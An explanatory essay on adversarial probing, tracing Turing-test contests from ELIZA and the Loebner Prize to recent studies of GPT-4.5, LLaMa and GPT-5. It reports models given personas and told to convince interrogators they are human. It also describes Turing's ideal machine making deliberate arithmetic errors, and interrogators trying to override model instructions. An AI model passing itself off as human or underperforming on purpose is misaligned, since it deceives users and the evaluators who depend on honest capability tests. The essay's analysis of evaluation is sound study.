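# How much adversarial probing is needed to tell genuine competence from narrow imitation

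## What separates competence from narrow imitation?

Adversarial probing means testing a person or a machine with questions that target a suspected weakness, usually to find out whether good answers come from an ability or from a trick that works on the questions people tend to ask. Teachers do it in oral examinations, and researchers do it with AI systems, especially language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The amount of probing a tester needs varies, as the following example of two schoolchildren shows.

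One pupil can multiply, and another has memorised the times table up to 12 × 12 but knows nothing else about multiplication. Both can correctly answer all 144 questions in the table. If the teacher then asks for 13 × 17, the first pupil works out 221 and the second can't answer.

The pupil who got to 221 has *competence*, an ability that holds across the range of tasks someone claims for it, including tasks unlike those seen before. The memoriser shows *narrow imitation*, which is good performance on the usual questions by a method that fails elsewhere in the claimed range. The rule or cue an imitator relies on is a *shortcut*. The memoriser's shortcut is a stored table. A chatbot's might be echoing the user's question, and a reading program's might be matching words between the question and the text.

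A *probe* is any single question, task or turn of conversation that a tester uses to learn how a system performs. Both 7 × 8 and 13 × 17 are probes, but only 13 × 17 is an *adversarial probe*, one the teacher picks because the suspected shortcut would get it wrong and a competent pupil would get it right. If the teacher instead draws the numbers by chance from a stated range, without targeting a weakness, the questions are *random probes*.

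Targeted probes help more when the shortcut covers more of the range being tested. Suppose a pupil has only memorised the multiplication table up to 12 × 12. If the claim is that the pupil can multiply any two whole numbers from 1 to 99, the table covers 144 of the 9,801 possible questions, and a random probe falls outside it more than 98% of the time. If the claim stops at 13 × 13, the table covers 144 of 169 questions, and a random probe falls outside it only about 15% of the time. A teacher who suspects the table stops at 12 can find the gap in either case with one question involving 13. If the suspicion is wrong, though, a targeted probe can mislead. A teacher who thought the pupil had memorised only the even numbers would ask for 7 × 9, hear 63, and wrongly conclude that the pupil could multiply.

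*Exposure* is the point at which there is enough evidence to conclude that a system is imitating. A pupil who blanks on 13 × 17 might just be nervous, but that is hard to believe if they also blank on 14 × 15 and 16 × 23. A *false pass* is judging an imitator competent, as when a teacher stops testing too early and certifies the memoriser. A *false fail* is judging a competent pupil or system to be an imitator or incapable.

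### Why a claim needs a range

A lookup table is enough for a job that never goes beyond it. A shopkeeper who sells at most twelve of anything, at whole-pound prices up to twelve pounds, could hire a pupil who has only memorised the times tables up to 12 × 12 and lose nothing. The pupil is competent over that range, so whether a pupil can multiply depends on which numbers are meant.

A tester can ask every question in a small range, but as the range grows this becomes impossible sooner than one might expect. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra considered a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers, which allows 2<sup>54</sup> multiplications, or about 18 million billion. In a passage quoted in Scenario Plus' *Classic Book Review*, he said that trying them all would take more than 10,000 years, even though each took only some tens of microseconds. Testers therefore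 have to sample, and Dijkstra argued in *Structured programming* that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. The memoriser's teacher has the same problem, because any run of correct answers could come from a bigger memorised table than the teacher had imagined.

Dijkstra, however, wanted a guarantee for every input, and a claim of ability is usually weaker than that. A pupil who gets one long multiplication in a hundred wrong can still multiply. If the claim allows some errors, a tester can use probability theory to calculate how many correct answers are enough to be confident in it, though no number of them would prove it.

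Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), described two boys who give the same correct answer to a multiplication problem, one by rote while thinking about cricket, the other by thinking about what he is doing. Their answers may look and sound identical, so Ryle proposed looking at what else a person can do. To judge whether a soldier hit the bull's eye through skill, we would ask whether he could get on or near it again if the wind strengthened, the range changed or the target moved. No single sign settles the question, but Ryle thought that "a modest assemblage of heterogeneous performances" generally does, beyond reasonable doubt. The performances have to be varied, because forty more shots at the same target in still air would add little evidence.

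Ryle was confident that a modest number of tests would do partly because he was writing about people, whose abilities tend to occur together in familiar ways. Machines can fail where nobody would think to look. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models on taxi rides in Manhattan. The models predicted the next turn almost perfectly. When the researchers introduced valid but unlikely detours, performance collapsed, and the street map they reconstructed from the models' predictions was full of impossible streets and flyovers. A tester who used only ordinary rides, even a million of them, would have wrongly passed the models.

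The same researchers trained models on the board game Othello. A model trained on randomly generated games passed their tests for a coherent picture of the board, but a model trained on human championship games did not. Van Duijn and colleagues attribute this to coverage, since random play reaches every part of the game while good play keeps to a small part of it. The failure therefore came from the training material rather than a fixed limit of that kind of model. A tester can therefore focus on cases that are legitimate but rare in that material.

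Language models doing arithmetic do not quite match either of the two pupils. According to 2025 work described in the same textbook, the models studied used a "bag of heuristics", many small rules that each handle a narrow numerical pattern. This is more than a stored table but less than the method taught in school. Whether it counts as competence again depends on how much of the claimed range the rules cover together, and there may be no single question like 13 × 17 that would show the models lack it.

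Testers can also look for competence by examining a model's internals instead of asking it questions. Van Duijn and colleagues rank this kind of evidence highest when it shows that a model encodes the relevant information and that changing the encoding changes the answer. They also report that such evidence is scarce. Collecting it requires access to a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so most of the research covers small models and narrow tasks. For other models and tasks, testers depend on questions.

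### Competence and performance

Wrong answers need to be interpreted as carefully as right ones, because a competent person can still make mistakes. The linguist Noam Chomsky gave the standard account of this in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), which separated competence, "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language", from performance, "the actual use of language in concrete situations". Recordings of natural speech are full of false starts, broken rules and changes of plan. Speakers forget, lose attention and make slips, but none of this shows that they don't know their own language. Chomsky's competence is the knowledge behind the behaviour, whereas a tester only needs the ability to hold wherever someone claims it does. The two ideas are still close, because a speaker who has mastered the rules can handle an unlimited range of sentences, most of them new.

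Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines, drawing on examples from infants and apes. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists instead showed infants puppet shows, which didn't require them to use their hands, the infants stared longer at objects floating without support than at objects resting on a surface. Firestone takes this to mean that the infants knew about gravity all along and that their natural behaviour had hidden it.

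In another of Firestone's cases, the failure persisted after researchers removed a possible obstacle. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but their vocal tracts may be unsuited to English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with American Sign Language instead. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Firestone thinks we can therefore feel safer concluding that the competence is missing.

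The pair of cases matters because anyone who wants to defend a system can abuse the distinction between competence and performance by blaming each failure on bad wording, a bad day or the wrong format. Firestone concedes that theorists still argue over the exact status of the distinction. In practice, though, such an excuse can be tested by identifying the obstacle, removing it and asking again.

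Van Duijn and colleagues state that neither passing nor failing a single test shows whether a language model has a capacity. A model may answer correctly because the test and its answers were in its training data, or because it relied on a surface cue. It may also fail because of the test's form, as when a model not trained to follow instructions cannot reply in the required format but still assigns the highest probability to the correct reply. People give false passes when they read human qualities into a machine too easily, and false fails when they dismiss an ability because the machine does not exercise it in a human way.

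### Turing's test and what it leaves open

The best-known proposal for testing a machine by questions alone comes from the mathematician Alan Turing. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a party game in which a man and a woman sit out of sight and type answers to questions. An *interrogator*, the person who chooses the probes, has to say which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In the usual version today, the interrogator questions a machine and a person and has to pick out the person.

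Turing compared his imitation game to the viva voce, an oral examination used to find out whether someone understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He imagined an examiner questioning a machine about its sonnet, which begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would not mind being compared to it, the machine replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one. This is adversarial probing in the full sense, because the examiner builds each question on the machine's last answer and chooses one that a prepared reply is unlikely to cover.

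In the same paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. A machine could therefore meet the forecast even if interrogators identified it in seven games out of ten, compared with five out of ten by blind guessing.

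Turing forecast that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. This forecast is easily mistaken for the test itself, which fixes hardly any such details. *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (Hayes and Ford, 1995) describes ten-minute conversations in which the machine succeeds 70% of the time, which doubles Turing's time limit and reverses his percentage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates the forecast from the test and treats the success rate, the time and the number of exchanges as settings that anyone running the test may adjust.

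Turing's forecast refers to an "average interrogator", but the rules of the imitation game don't specify the interrogator's skill, and Hayes and Ford object that the result depends crucially on it. They also call the game an experiment designed to detect nothing. If the interrogator finds no difference, either the machine is genuinely competent or the interrogator didn't know which questions would expose it, and there is always another question to try. They are right that the game can't provide certainty, but the same is true of testing a soldier with his rifle. People still stop testing soldiers at some point, but the game has no rule for when to stop.

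Turing's estimate also depended on the conditions. In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, he said that the judge could ask "anything", and that it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts the discussion in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. The organisers of the first Loebner Prize contest, in 1991, instead confined each conversation to a single announced topic. Turing suggested using several interrogators and compiling statistics, but did not specify how many interrogators.

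Turing accepted that his test might fail some competent machines so that a pass would be meaningful. A machine might think very differently from a person and lose the game because of it. He called this objection "a very strong one", but answered that nobody need worry about it if a machine does play well. The game even gives a competent machine reasons to answer badly, since Turing expected a good player to make deliberate arithmetic mistakes. In his sample dialogue, the witness takes thirty seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and gives an answer that is wrong by a hundred.

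Not every tester can make Turing's choice. The amount of probing needed depends on who is asking, the range of questions, how long and how often they ask, and which error does more harm. A school that passes a student who has only memorised the answers can correct the mistake next term. For someone testing whether an AI system could help build a weapon, a false fail is the more harmful error, because people would then release the system believing it could not help.

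## How quickly were programs exposed in the restricted Turing test contests?

ELIZA, the best known of the early programs that could keep up a typed conversation, used very simple methods, and most of the programs that competed for the Loebner Prize in the 1990s used the same ones. Anyone who knows those methods can think of questions that expose the programs. Most of the judges in the first contest didn't know them, and the rules prohibited some of the best questions.

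### ELIZA and PARRY

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at MIT between 1964 and 1966. The program searches the user's sentence for a keyword and uses a scripted rule to build the reply. Often the reply is the user's own sentence with the pronouns swapped. *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (Hutchens, 1997) reprints a sample conversation in which a young woman types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here". ELIZA changes "my" to "your" and "me" to "you", and returns "Your boyfriend made you come here". Other keywords trigger a prepared line, so when she mentions her mother, ELIZA replies "Tell me more about your family". If nothing in the sentence matches, a program of this kind uses a stock phrase that fits almost anywhere, such as "Go on".

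ELIZA's most famous script imitates a Rogerian psychotherapist, who draws patients out by reflecting their statements back to them. Answering a question with another question seems normal for a therapist, so the program's ignorance rarely shows. Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a program and still asked to be left alone with it. The organisers of the first Loebner contest interviewed members of the public as possible judges and had them chat with ELIZA on a laptop with no wires attached. Over half of the applicants said they had been talking to a human, according to *Turing Test, Etc.* (Seibel, 1992).

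Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist inspired by ELIZA, built PARRY to act like a patient with paranoia. PARRY tracks the conversation and its own simulated mood, and its replies turn angry when the interviewer provokes it. It also changes the subject, as in one interview where a doctor asks for more detail about the patient's troubles and PARRY asks whether he knows anything about bookies, which leads to a story about a bookie who didn't pay up.

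In 1972 Colby and his colleagues gave psychiatrists transcripts of typed interviews with PARRY and with real paranoid patients, and asked them to pick out the program. The psychiatrists did no better than chance. Shieber (1994) repeats the usual explanation in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, which is that real paranoid patients also ignore questions and say things that don't follow, so PARRY's failures to understand looked like symptoms. Weizenbaum mocked the experiment by announcing his own model of infantile autism, which never responded and so needed only a typewriter with no computer attached.

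The psychiatrists were also reading conversations that somebody else had conducted, so they couldn't choose the questions or follow up on suspicious replies. Their expertise was in paranoia, which Colby had built PARRY to simulate. A programmer who had seen ELIZA's script would have brought a different kind of knowledge.

### The contest of November 1991

The first Loebner contest took place on 8 November 1991 at the Computer Museum in Boston. Hugh Loebner, a New York theatre equipment manufacturer, sponsored the prize, and Robert Epstein of the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies organised the event. The philosopher Daniel Dennett chaired the prize committee, which included Weizenbaum. Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist, was a referee and became the contest's most detailed critic.

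The committee knew that no program of the time could succeed in an open conversation. To give the entrants a chance, it made the contest a *restricted Turing test*, in which each conversation had to stay on one announced topic. A second rule banned "trickery or guile" and required judges to talk as they would to another person. The committee recruited the judges through a newspaper advertisement that asked for little more than typing, and picked people with no special expertise in computer science, partly to guard further against sophisticated questioning. Loebner had insisted on a prize every year, and the committee would have had little basis for choosing a winner if the judges had dismissed every entry within a minute. The restrictions therefore made sense for ranking programs, but less sense for finding out whether any of them could converse.

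Ten judges were supposed to spend about fifteen minutes at each of ten terminals, six running programs and four connected to people. Faulty rented computers delayed the start by almost two hours and left only two people connected. The organisers then cut each conversation to about seven minutes to meet the press's deadlines. The programs' topics were burgundy wines, dry martinis, small talk, whimsical conversation, dissatisfactions in relationships and second-grade school subjects. The two people talked about Shakespeare and women's clothing. Each judge ranked all eight terminals from least to most human and drew a line where they thought the machines ended and the people began.

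On average the judges ranked both people above all six programs, but the lines they drew to separate people from programs were less accurate. In eight of the 60 judgements of programs (13%), a judge took a program for a person. The winner, Joseph Weintraub's whimsical conversation program, a version of his commercial PC Therapist, fooled five of the ten judges. Colby's program on relationships fooled two, a simulated seven-year-old fooled one, and the other three programs fooled none.

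Some judges also took Cynthia Clay, the Shakespeare enthusiast, for a machine, at least one of them because they thought no human would know that much about Shakespeare. Shieber says three judges made this mistake, but Seibel says two, as does Epstein in a message that Shieber quotes. There were 20 judgements of people in all, so the error rate was 15% or 10%, roughly the same as for the programs.

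The form may have caused a few of the errors. The organisers had told judges to expect at least two humans, and the breakdown left exactly two. A judge who mistook Clay for a machine and followed the instructions therefore had to label a program as human. Epstein replied that this could have happened in only two cases, and that three of the five judges fooled by Weintraub's program had ranked it above one or both of the real people. Excluding those two cases leaves six errors, most of them probably still about one program.

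Weintraub's program had thousands of stored quotations and jokes, and a few ELIZA-style rules for turning the judge's words around. One judge, seemingly out of annoyance and not as a test, complained, "You're trying to make this difficult for me aren't you?" The program swapped the pronouns to get "I am trying to make this difficult for you aren't i", and put the stock opening "What makes you think" in front of it. A person would have dropped the "aren't you", which only asks for agreement, but the program treated it as part of the complaint. A judge who suspected pronoun swapping could have exposed it within the contest's rules by asking an ordinary question ending in "isn't it?" or "aren't you?"

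Rose-Ann San Martino, another judge, told Seibel that she treated every terminal as "human until proven computer" and tried to have interesting conversations. Lori, the seven-year-old, answered her questions about maths and about learning to read with the same sentence about how "acts are the way we make changes". San Martino said the two biggest giveaways were repeated answers and unanswered questions. But she felt that the whimsical program had a personality, and she was a little sad to learn afterwards that it wasn't a person.

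The judges could ask only a few questions. Shieber reprints three exchanges with the winning program, and the replies arrived 61, 79 and 85 seconds after the judge's message. At that pace, a judge could ask five or six questions in a seven-minute conversation. Half of the judges therefore gave Weintraub's program a false pass after perhaps half a dozen probes, most of which weren't designed to test anything in particular. Builders could reduce that number further. Hutchens mentions a contestant whose program typed so slowly that judges could ask it only one or two questions per session.

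Experts at the museum said they could tell almost immediately which terminals were run by programs and which by people, but they said so after the contest had ended. Seibel, who bought the transcripts, could usually tell "within a page or two". The 80 conversations averaged about two pages each (169 pages in total), so he sometimes needed most of a conversation.

### What the judges weren't allowed to ask

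At the press conference afterwards, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub said he would type gibberish and see whether the program repeated it later. This is a good probe because a person would ask what the gibberish meant, while a program that stores and recycles the user's words might well repeat it. But the referees had discussed this exact probe the night before and counted it as trickery, which the rules forbade. Weintraub also suggested asking the same question several times, which would reveal a small stock of replies, but Shieber ruled that out too.

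The referees struggled to decide which questions counted as natural conversation. Someone suggested allowing anything you might say to a stranger in the next seat on an aeroplane. If the topic was Washington, DC, you might ask whether the city has any zoos, but asking whether it is bigger than a breadbasket would be a trick question. Shieber thought it odd to ask whether there are many marmosets in Washington but fine to ask whether there are many in the Washington zoo. The breadbasket question is easy for anyone who knows what a city is and hard for a program that matches keywords, so requiring natural conversation removed much of what separates the two. Dennett had warned in 1985 that tacit limits on judges' questions often lead people to drastically overestimate computer systems. He later called the contest a "truncated, dumbed down version" of the Turing test in his foreword to Epstein's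 *Parsing the Turing Test* (2008).

Weintraub's choice of topic gave his program even more protection. Whimsical conversation is a style rather than a subject, and his program produced one non sequitur after another. A judge who asks about the weather and gets a groan and a joke can't call the reply wrong, because the terminal was labeled as whimsical. When the program said something apt, the judge could take it as wit. Shieber calls this "PARRY's finesse", after Colby's program, and argues that it makes the entry unfalsifiable. Asking more questions doesn't help much if neither a good answer nor a bad one counts against the program. He overstates the case slightly. Even whimsical people usually make sense from one line to the next and don't use phrases like the program's "aren't i", and five of the ten judges did mark the program as a machine.

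Shieber's deeper objection is that the committee restricted the *domain*, the subject matter, when it needed to restrict the *task*, the thing a program has to do. By the 1990s machines could handle a financial task such as withdrawing money from an account, but holding a conversation about finance is as hard as holding any other conversation, because nearly anything can come up. During the contest a judge asked Clay why people called the politician Mario Cuomo "Hamlet on the Hudson". The referees at her shoulder wondered whether the question was about Shakespeare or New York politics, but Clay answered "His brooding". Shieber compares the restriction to having Charles Babbage, the Victorian designer of calculating machines, build a machine that multiplied only even numbers, which would have been no easier.

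A claim of competence needs a stated range, which a well-defined task supplies and a topic doesn't. Testers can also count the right and wrong answers on such a task. But Shieber admits that restricted tasks can encourage tricks. At the Message Understanding Conferences, where researchers tested programs that process written language, entrants had drifted over several years towards keyword-spotting and template-matching because these scored well. He concluded that any test easy enough for the technology of his day would reward tricks. He compared such a test to a prize for human-powered flight in 1492, which somebody would win with springs on his shoes and somebody else would win the next year with bigger springs. At the second contest, in December 1992, Weintraub won again with the same approach, this time under the topic "men vs. women".

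### One topic, then any topic

The third contest, in San Diego in December 1993, kept the single topics but gave the judges more than twice as much time as in 1991. Education Week's *Focus on Technology* (1994) describes eight judges from the media, who each had a ten-minute and an eight-minute conversation with every terminal. Five terminals had people behind them and three ran software. The magazine's list of results includes no judge who mistook a program for a person, though five of the eight mistook one of the people for a program. The extra time may not explain why no program was listed as fooling a judge, because the judges and most of the topics had also changed since 1991. Weintraub won for the third time with a program that still repeated judges' own words. It told one judge "I'm sure you said I should tell you" and then repeated the judge's opening line.

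Thomas Whalen won the 1994 contest with TIPS, a system he had developed to answer questions in ordinary English about a particular subject. The format suited it because judges had to keep to one subject. In 1995 the organisers let judges talk about anything, ask trick questions and type nonsense. Whalen tried to keep the conversation narrow by giving TIPS the character of a night cleaner who could barely read, never saw prime-time television and was in trouble at work over a stolen radio. He hoped judges would ask about this story, since he had prepared answers to those questions.

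According to Whalen's account, as Hutchens summarises it, the judges preferred their own topics to those the program offered. They said things nobody would say to a stranger, because they were trying to spot the computer. They tolerated irrelevant replies more readily than "I don't know". They agreed that TIPS had the best-defined personality of any entry but gave it no credit for that.

In one 1995 transcript, the cleaner said his stomach had been bad all week because of his boss. The judge's third question was whether he was taking Pepto, a stomach medicine, and he replied that he had never stolen anything in his life. The program had apparently linked "taking" to theft. For the next few turns it said little more than "Huh?" and "Beats me", but when the judge asked where he worked, it recovered and named a university and a building. A judge who asked only about the job could have talked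 to it for a long time without noticing anything wrong. Weintraub's PC Therapist, which won that year, also had trouble with open topics. When asked who the blues singer Muddy Waters was, it replied with a saying about people who drink only water.

Hutchens reports that the programs did considerably worse in 1995 than in earlier years. He attributes this to the judges' freedom in questioning and to their background, since all of them worked in or around the computer industry. Both changed in the same year, so the results don't show which mattered more. To ask about Muddy Waters, for example, a judge had to be allowed to ask the question and also had to think of it.

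The builders were learning too. Hutchens, a programmer from Perth, Australia, entered the 1996 contest with a program he wrote in a month, to show how little it took. He read the transcripts of every earlier contest and found that the biggest giveaway was word-for-word repetition, as San Martino had noticed in 1991. He made sure that his program, HeX, never repeated itself, and had it check each sentence for the judges' usual tricks, such as arithmetic questions and made-up words, and answer them with a joke. HeX won the contest. An adversarial probe works because the builder hasn't prepared for it, and builders could use published transcripts to prepare for the probes judges had already used. Judges would have needed new questions every year to expose programs as quickly as before.

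The organisers didn't consistently use expert judges after 1995. A judge at the 1997 contest, writing in Salon (1997), recalled Loebner telling her that she didn't need technical expertise and that her lack of experience could even be a plus. The time limits also changed. Judges had five minutes with each program or person in 2003, at least twenty minutes for a pair from 2004 to 2007, five minutes for a pair in 2008 and 2009, and twenty-five minutes for a pair from 2010. Because the judges and time limits varied, success rates from different years aren't directly comparable.

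### The 2008 contest and the two-question claim

In the 2008 final, at the University of Reading, each judge had five minutes to talk with two hidden partners on a split screen, an average of two and a half minutes per partner. The judges could ask about anything. Elbot, the winning program, convinced three of the twelve judges that it was human, and two other programs convinced one judge each.

Floridi, Taddeo and Turilli (2009), three philosophers who served as judges, reported in *Turing's Imitation Game* that a couple of questions and answers were usually enough to identify the machines. Floridi opened one conversation by asking, "if we shake hands, whose hand am I holding?" The human objected that the conversation shouldn't mention bodily contact, while the program, Jabberwacky, said something about living in eternity. Jabberwacky also failed his last two questions, which asked how many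 CDs he could store in a jewellery box he said he was holding, and what was wrong with a sentence that gave the UK four capitals, said there were three and named two of them.

Floridi and colleagues were scathing about other judges, who had spent their few minutes on questions such as "are you a computer?" and "do you believe in God?". A person and a program can both answer yes or no to these, so the answer doesn't help the judge tell them apart. Floridi and colleagues compared the task to the game of twenty questions, where a good question is one for which any answer would greatly change what you believe. They added that the question should be impossible to answer without understanding it. They suspected that if every judge had followed this advice, the first question would almost always have been enough to expose the program.

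The contest's organisers checked the transcripts. In *Hidden interlocutor misidentification in practical Turing Tests*, Shah and Warwick (2010) wrote that Floridi's team took part in nine of the final's ninety-six tests and identified their partners correctly less than 56% of the time, which is consistent with five correct out of nine. The team had several times mistaken a machine for a human or a human for a machine without noticing, and their paper counted some of these mistakes as successes.

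Shah and Warwick had an interest in defending their own event, and nine tests are very few. But they could check the judges' verdicts against whether each judge had been talking to a person or a program, while Floridi and colleagues were partly reporting how sure they had felt. The advice about which questions to ask may still be sound, since Jabberwacky's answers are hopeless. The claim that two questions are enough is weaker. The experts' remarks in Boston in 1991 are also harder to rely on, because they too described how quickly the experts had felt certain.

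### Eugene Goostman

Kevin Warwick, one of the organisers of the 2008 Loebner contest, ran a similar contest outside the Loebner series at the Royal Society in London in June 2014, with thirty judges, five programs and no restriction on topic. The winner was Eugene Goostman, which three programmers had been developing since 2001 and which had finished second in the Loebner contests of 2005 and 2008. It poses as a thirteen-year-old boy from Odesa in Ukraine with a pet guinea pig. Vladimir Veselov, one of its creators, said a boy that age is "not too old to know everything and not too young to know nothing". The boy is also supposed to be writing in a foreign language, so judges forgive his grammar. The persona excuses the program's mistakes, as PARRY's did, though to a lesser degree than whimsy does.

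A third of the judges thought Goostman was human, and Warwick announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time. He treated Turing's forecast about an average interrogator as a pass mark. By that standard, Weintraub's program had already passed in 1991, when five of ten judges thought it was human.

| Test | Time | Judges | Rules | How often the most successful program fooled judges |
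|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARRY, 1972 | No conversation; judges read transcripts | Psychiatrists | Psychiatric interviews that others had conducted | Judges did no better than chance |
| Loebner, 1991 | About 7 minutes per terminal | 10 members of the public | One topic, no "trickery or guile" | 5 of 10 judges (all six programs together: 8 of 60 judgements) |
| Loebner, 1993 | 18 minutes per terminal, in two sittings | 8 from the media | One topic | No case listed |
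| Loebner final, 2008 | 5 minutes for a pair | 12, including philosophers and a journalist | Any topic | 3 of 12 judges |
| Royal Society, 2014 | 5 minutes for a pair | 30, including an AI professor and an actor | Any topic | 33% of judges |

Judges did not consistently make fewer mistakes in longer conversations. They had less time in 2008 than in 1991, yet the best program fooled a smaller share of them, perhaps because they could ask anything and compare the program with a human on the same screen. The samples are too small to support a firm conclusion, though. If one judge in 1991 had decided differently, the share fooled by the winner would have changed by ten percentage points.

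A few days after the announcement, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson tried a version of Goostman on a public website, which may have been older than the one at the Royal Society. In *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, he reports that he first asked which is bigger, a shoebox or Mount Everest. Goostman said it couldn't choose right now and asked where he was from. When he asked how many legs a camel has, it guessed between two and four, "Maybe, three?" He then asked about millipedes, and when he asked how many legs an ant has, Goostman repeated its camel answer word for word.

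A bored teenager might dodge the first question or joke about the second, but it is much harder to explain why he would repeat the joke word for word when asked about the ant. Four questions were therefore enough to expose the program by a fairly strict standard. Aaronson had an advantage because he knew from the start that he was talking to a program, and some of his readers complained that he had ignored Goostman's questions about his job. Veselov didn't dispute the verdict. He said that the contest's conditions had made it easier for the program, and that a lot of work remained before robots could talk.

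Aaronson's opening question is nearly the same as the one about Washington and the breadbasket, which the 1991 referees would have disallowed. The 2014 rules allowed it, but a third of the judges still thought they had talked to a boy from Odesa.

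## Do longer conversations or better interrogators expose today's language models?

The chatbot Eugene Goostman revealed that it was a machine by repeating a joke word for word. Language models seldom make that mistake, because they compose a new reply to each message instead of choosing a stored one. People who question them for five or even fifteen minutes often can't tell them from a person. Yet in other experiments almost everyone identified the machine, even though the interrogators were no more expert. The choice of model and the researchers' instructions to it seem to explain more of this difference than the length of the conversation.

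### Four questions in five minutes

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, analysed 1,023 games in the format most people now mean by the Turing test. An interrogator typed to two hidden witnesses at once on a split screen, one a person and one a machine, and had up to five minutes to decide which was the person. The players were 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Everyone played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness.

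The median game lasted 4.2 minutes, with eight messages in each conversation. Interrogators therefore asked each witness about four questions, slightly fewer than the 1991 judges asked on their slow terminals.

The machines included three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and older GPT-4o, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. All three received basic instructions to convince the interrogator in a Turing test that they were human. The instructions also included recent news and other facts a human player would know, such as the psychology department's current classes. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also had the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

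With the persona, GPT-4.5 was judged to be the human in 73% of its games. If interrogators couldn't tell the difference, they would choose the machine half the time, so they found GPT-4.5 more convincing than the real person it was paired with. LLaMa with the persona was judged human in 56% of its games. Without the persona, the rates were 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for LLaMa. GPT-4o was tested only without the persona and was judged human in 21% of its games.

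A machine may score near 50% because it imitates people very well or because the interrogators are clicking at random. To check for random clicking, Jones and Bergen added ELIZA, the pronoun-swapping program from the 1960s. Random clicking would have given ELIZA about 50% too, but interrogators chose it as the human in only 23% of games, so most of them were paying attention and could spot a weak imitator.

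ELIZA still won nearly a quarter of its games, slightly more than GPT-4o. Some interrogators judged it human because it seemed sarcastic or too rude to be an AI. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, take ELIZA's score as a sign that the test conditions were poor. That seems too harsh, since these interrogators weren't careless and based their choices on what they expected of an AI. But catching ELIZA takes very little skill, so the check rules out random guessing without showing that anyone asked questions that would expose a modern model.

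### What the interrogators asked

Interrogators made small talk about the witness's day, job or other personal details in 61% of games, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of all games. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined. Questions about the weather and about human experiences were the least effective. Jones and Bergen suggest this is because people have written a great deal about being in love or feeling the wind on their face, and models learn from that writing.

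Interrogators were most often right when they typed something strange, such as random letters or nonsense words, or tried to override the model's instructions, but few did either. In 1991, Joseph Weintraub recommended a tactic close to typing gibberish for exposing his own program. People can easily react to nonsense, but a model may not have learned how people react.

These figures don't show whether the probes themselves worked. The interrogators who thought of them may have been sharp enough to win anyway, and Jones and Bergen say they can't tell which explanation is right. Researchers could find out by teaching the probes to a random half of the interrogators.

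The undergraduates did better than the Prolific workers. They chose LLaMa with the persona as the human in 45% of games, against 65% for the workers, and they were more accurate with every strategy but one. Students questioning fellow students could ask about campus slang or where to have lunch, and Jones and Bergen think this shared background may have helped. The students still chose GPT-4.5 over their fellow students 69% of the time.

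### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Five minutes may be too short, so Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games with only Prolific workers and made every game last the full fifteen minutes. The median conversation had 22 messages, or about eleven questions to each witness. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

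The effect of the extra time can't be measured from GPT-5's score, because GPT-5 never played the short game. LLaMa and ELIZA played both. Among Prolific workers, LLaMa's score fell from 65% to 56% and ELIZA's from 27% to 17%. Both scores would be expected to fall if more time helps interrogators, but with between 70 and 150 games per figure, each drop could be luck, and the two studies used different people. Even if all of LLaMa's drop was real, interrogators with fifteen minutes still did no better than chance against it.

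The shorter games give mixed evidence on whether more time helps interrogators. Those who played longer were right more often about LLaMa and less often about ELIZA. But they could stop whenever they liked, and someone who recognised ELIZA at once had little reason to go on. In the fifteen-minute games, where nobody could stop early, the number of messages made no difference to accuracy.

So a shortage of time doesn't explain why these interrogators failed, at least in tests of up to 15 minutes. The result is weaker evidence of what a determined interrogator could do in the same time, because eleven questions about someone's weekend may provide little more evidence than four. Jones and Bergen suggest that tests of an hour or more might be harder to pass.

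### Experiments in which people caught the machine

*The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand that had no time limit. Each interrogator used two laptops, one connected to a person and the other to OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, and labelled each "human" or "computer" when ready to decide. Of the 37 interrogators, 36 labelled them correctly. They took 14 minutes on average.

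The same researchers also ran Turing's original party game, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Only 16 of 37 interrogators identified the man, although they spent 24 minutes on average. By Turing's standard, a machine passes if interrogators identify it no more often than they identify the man, and GPT-4-Turbo failed by a wide margin.

Temtsin and colleagues argue that a five-minute limit discourages interrogators from examining the witnesses further. In their own data, however, duration had no significant effect on whether an interrogator was right. The analysis had little chance of detecting such an effect for GPT-4-Turbo, because only one person was wrong about it.

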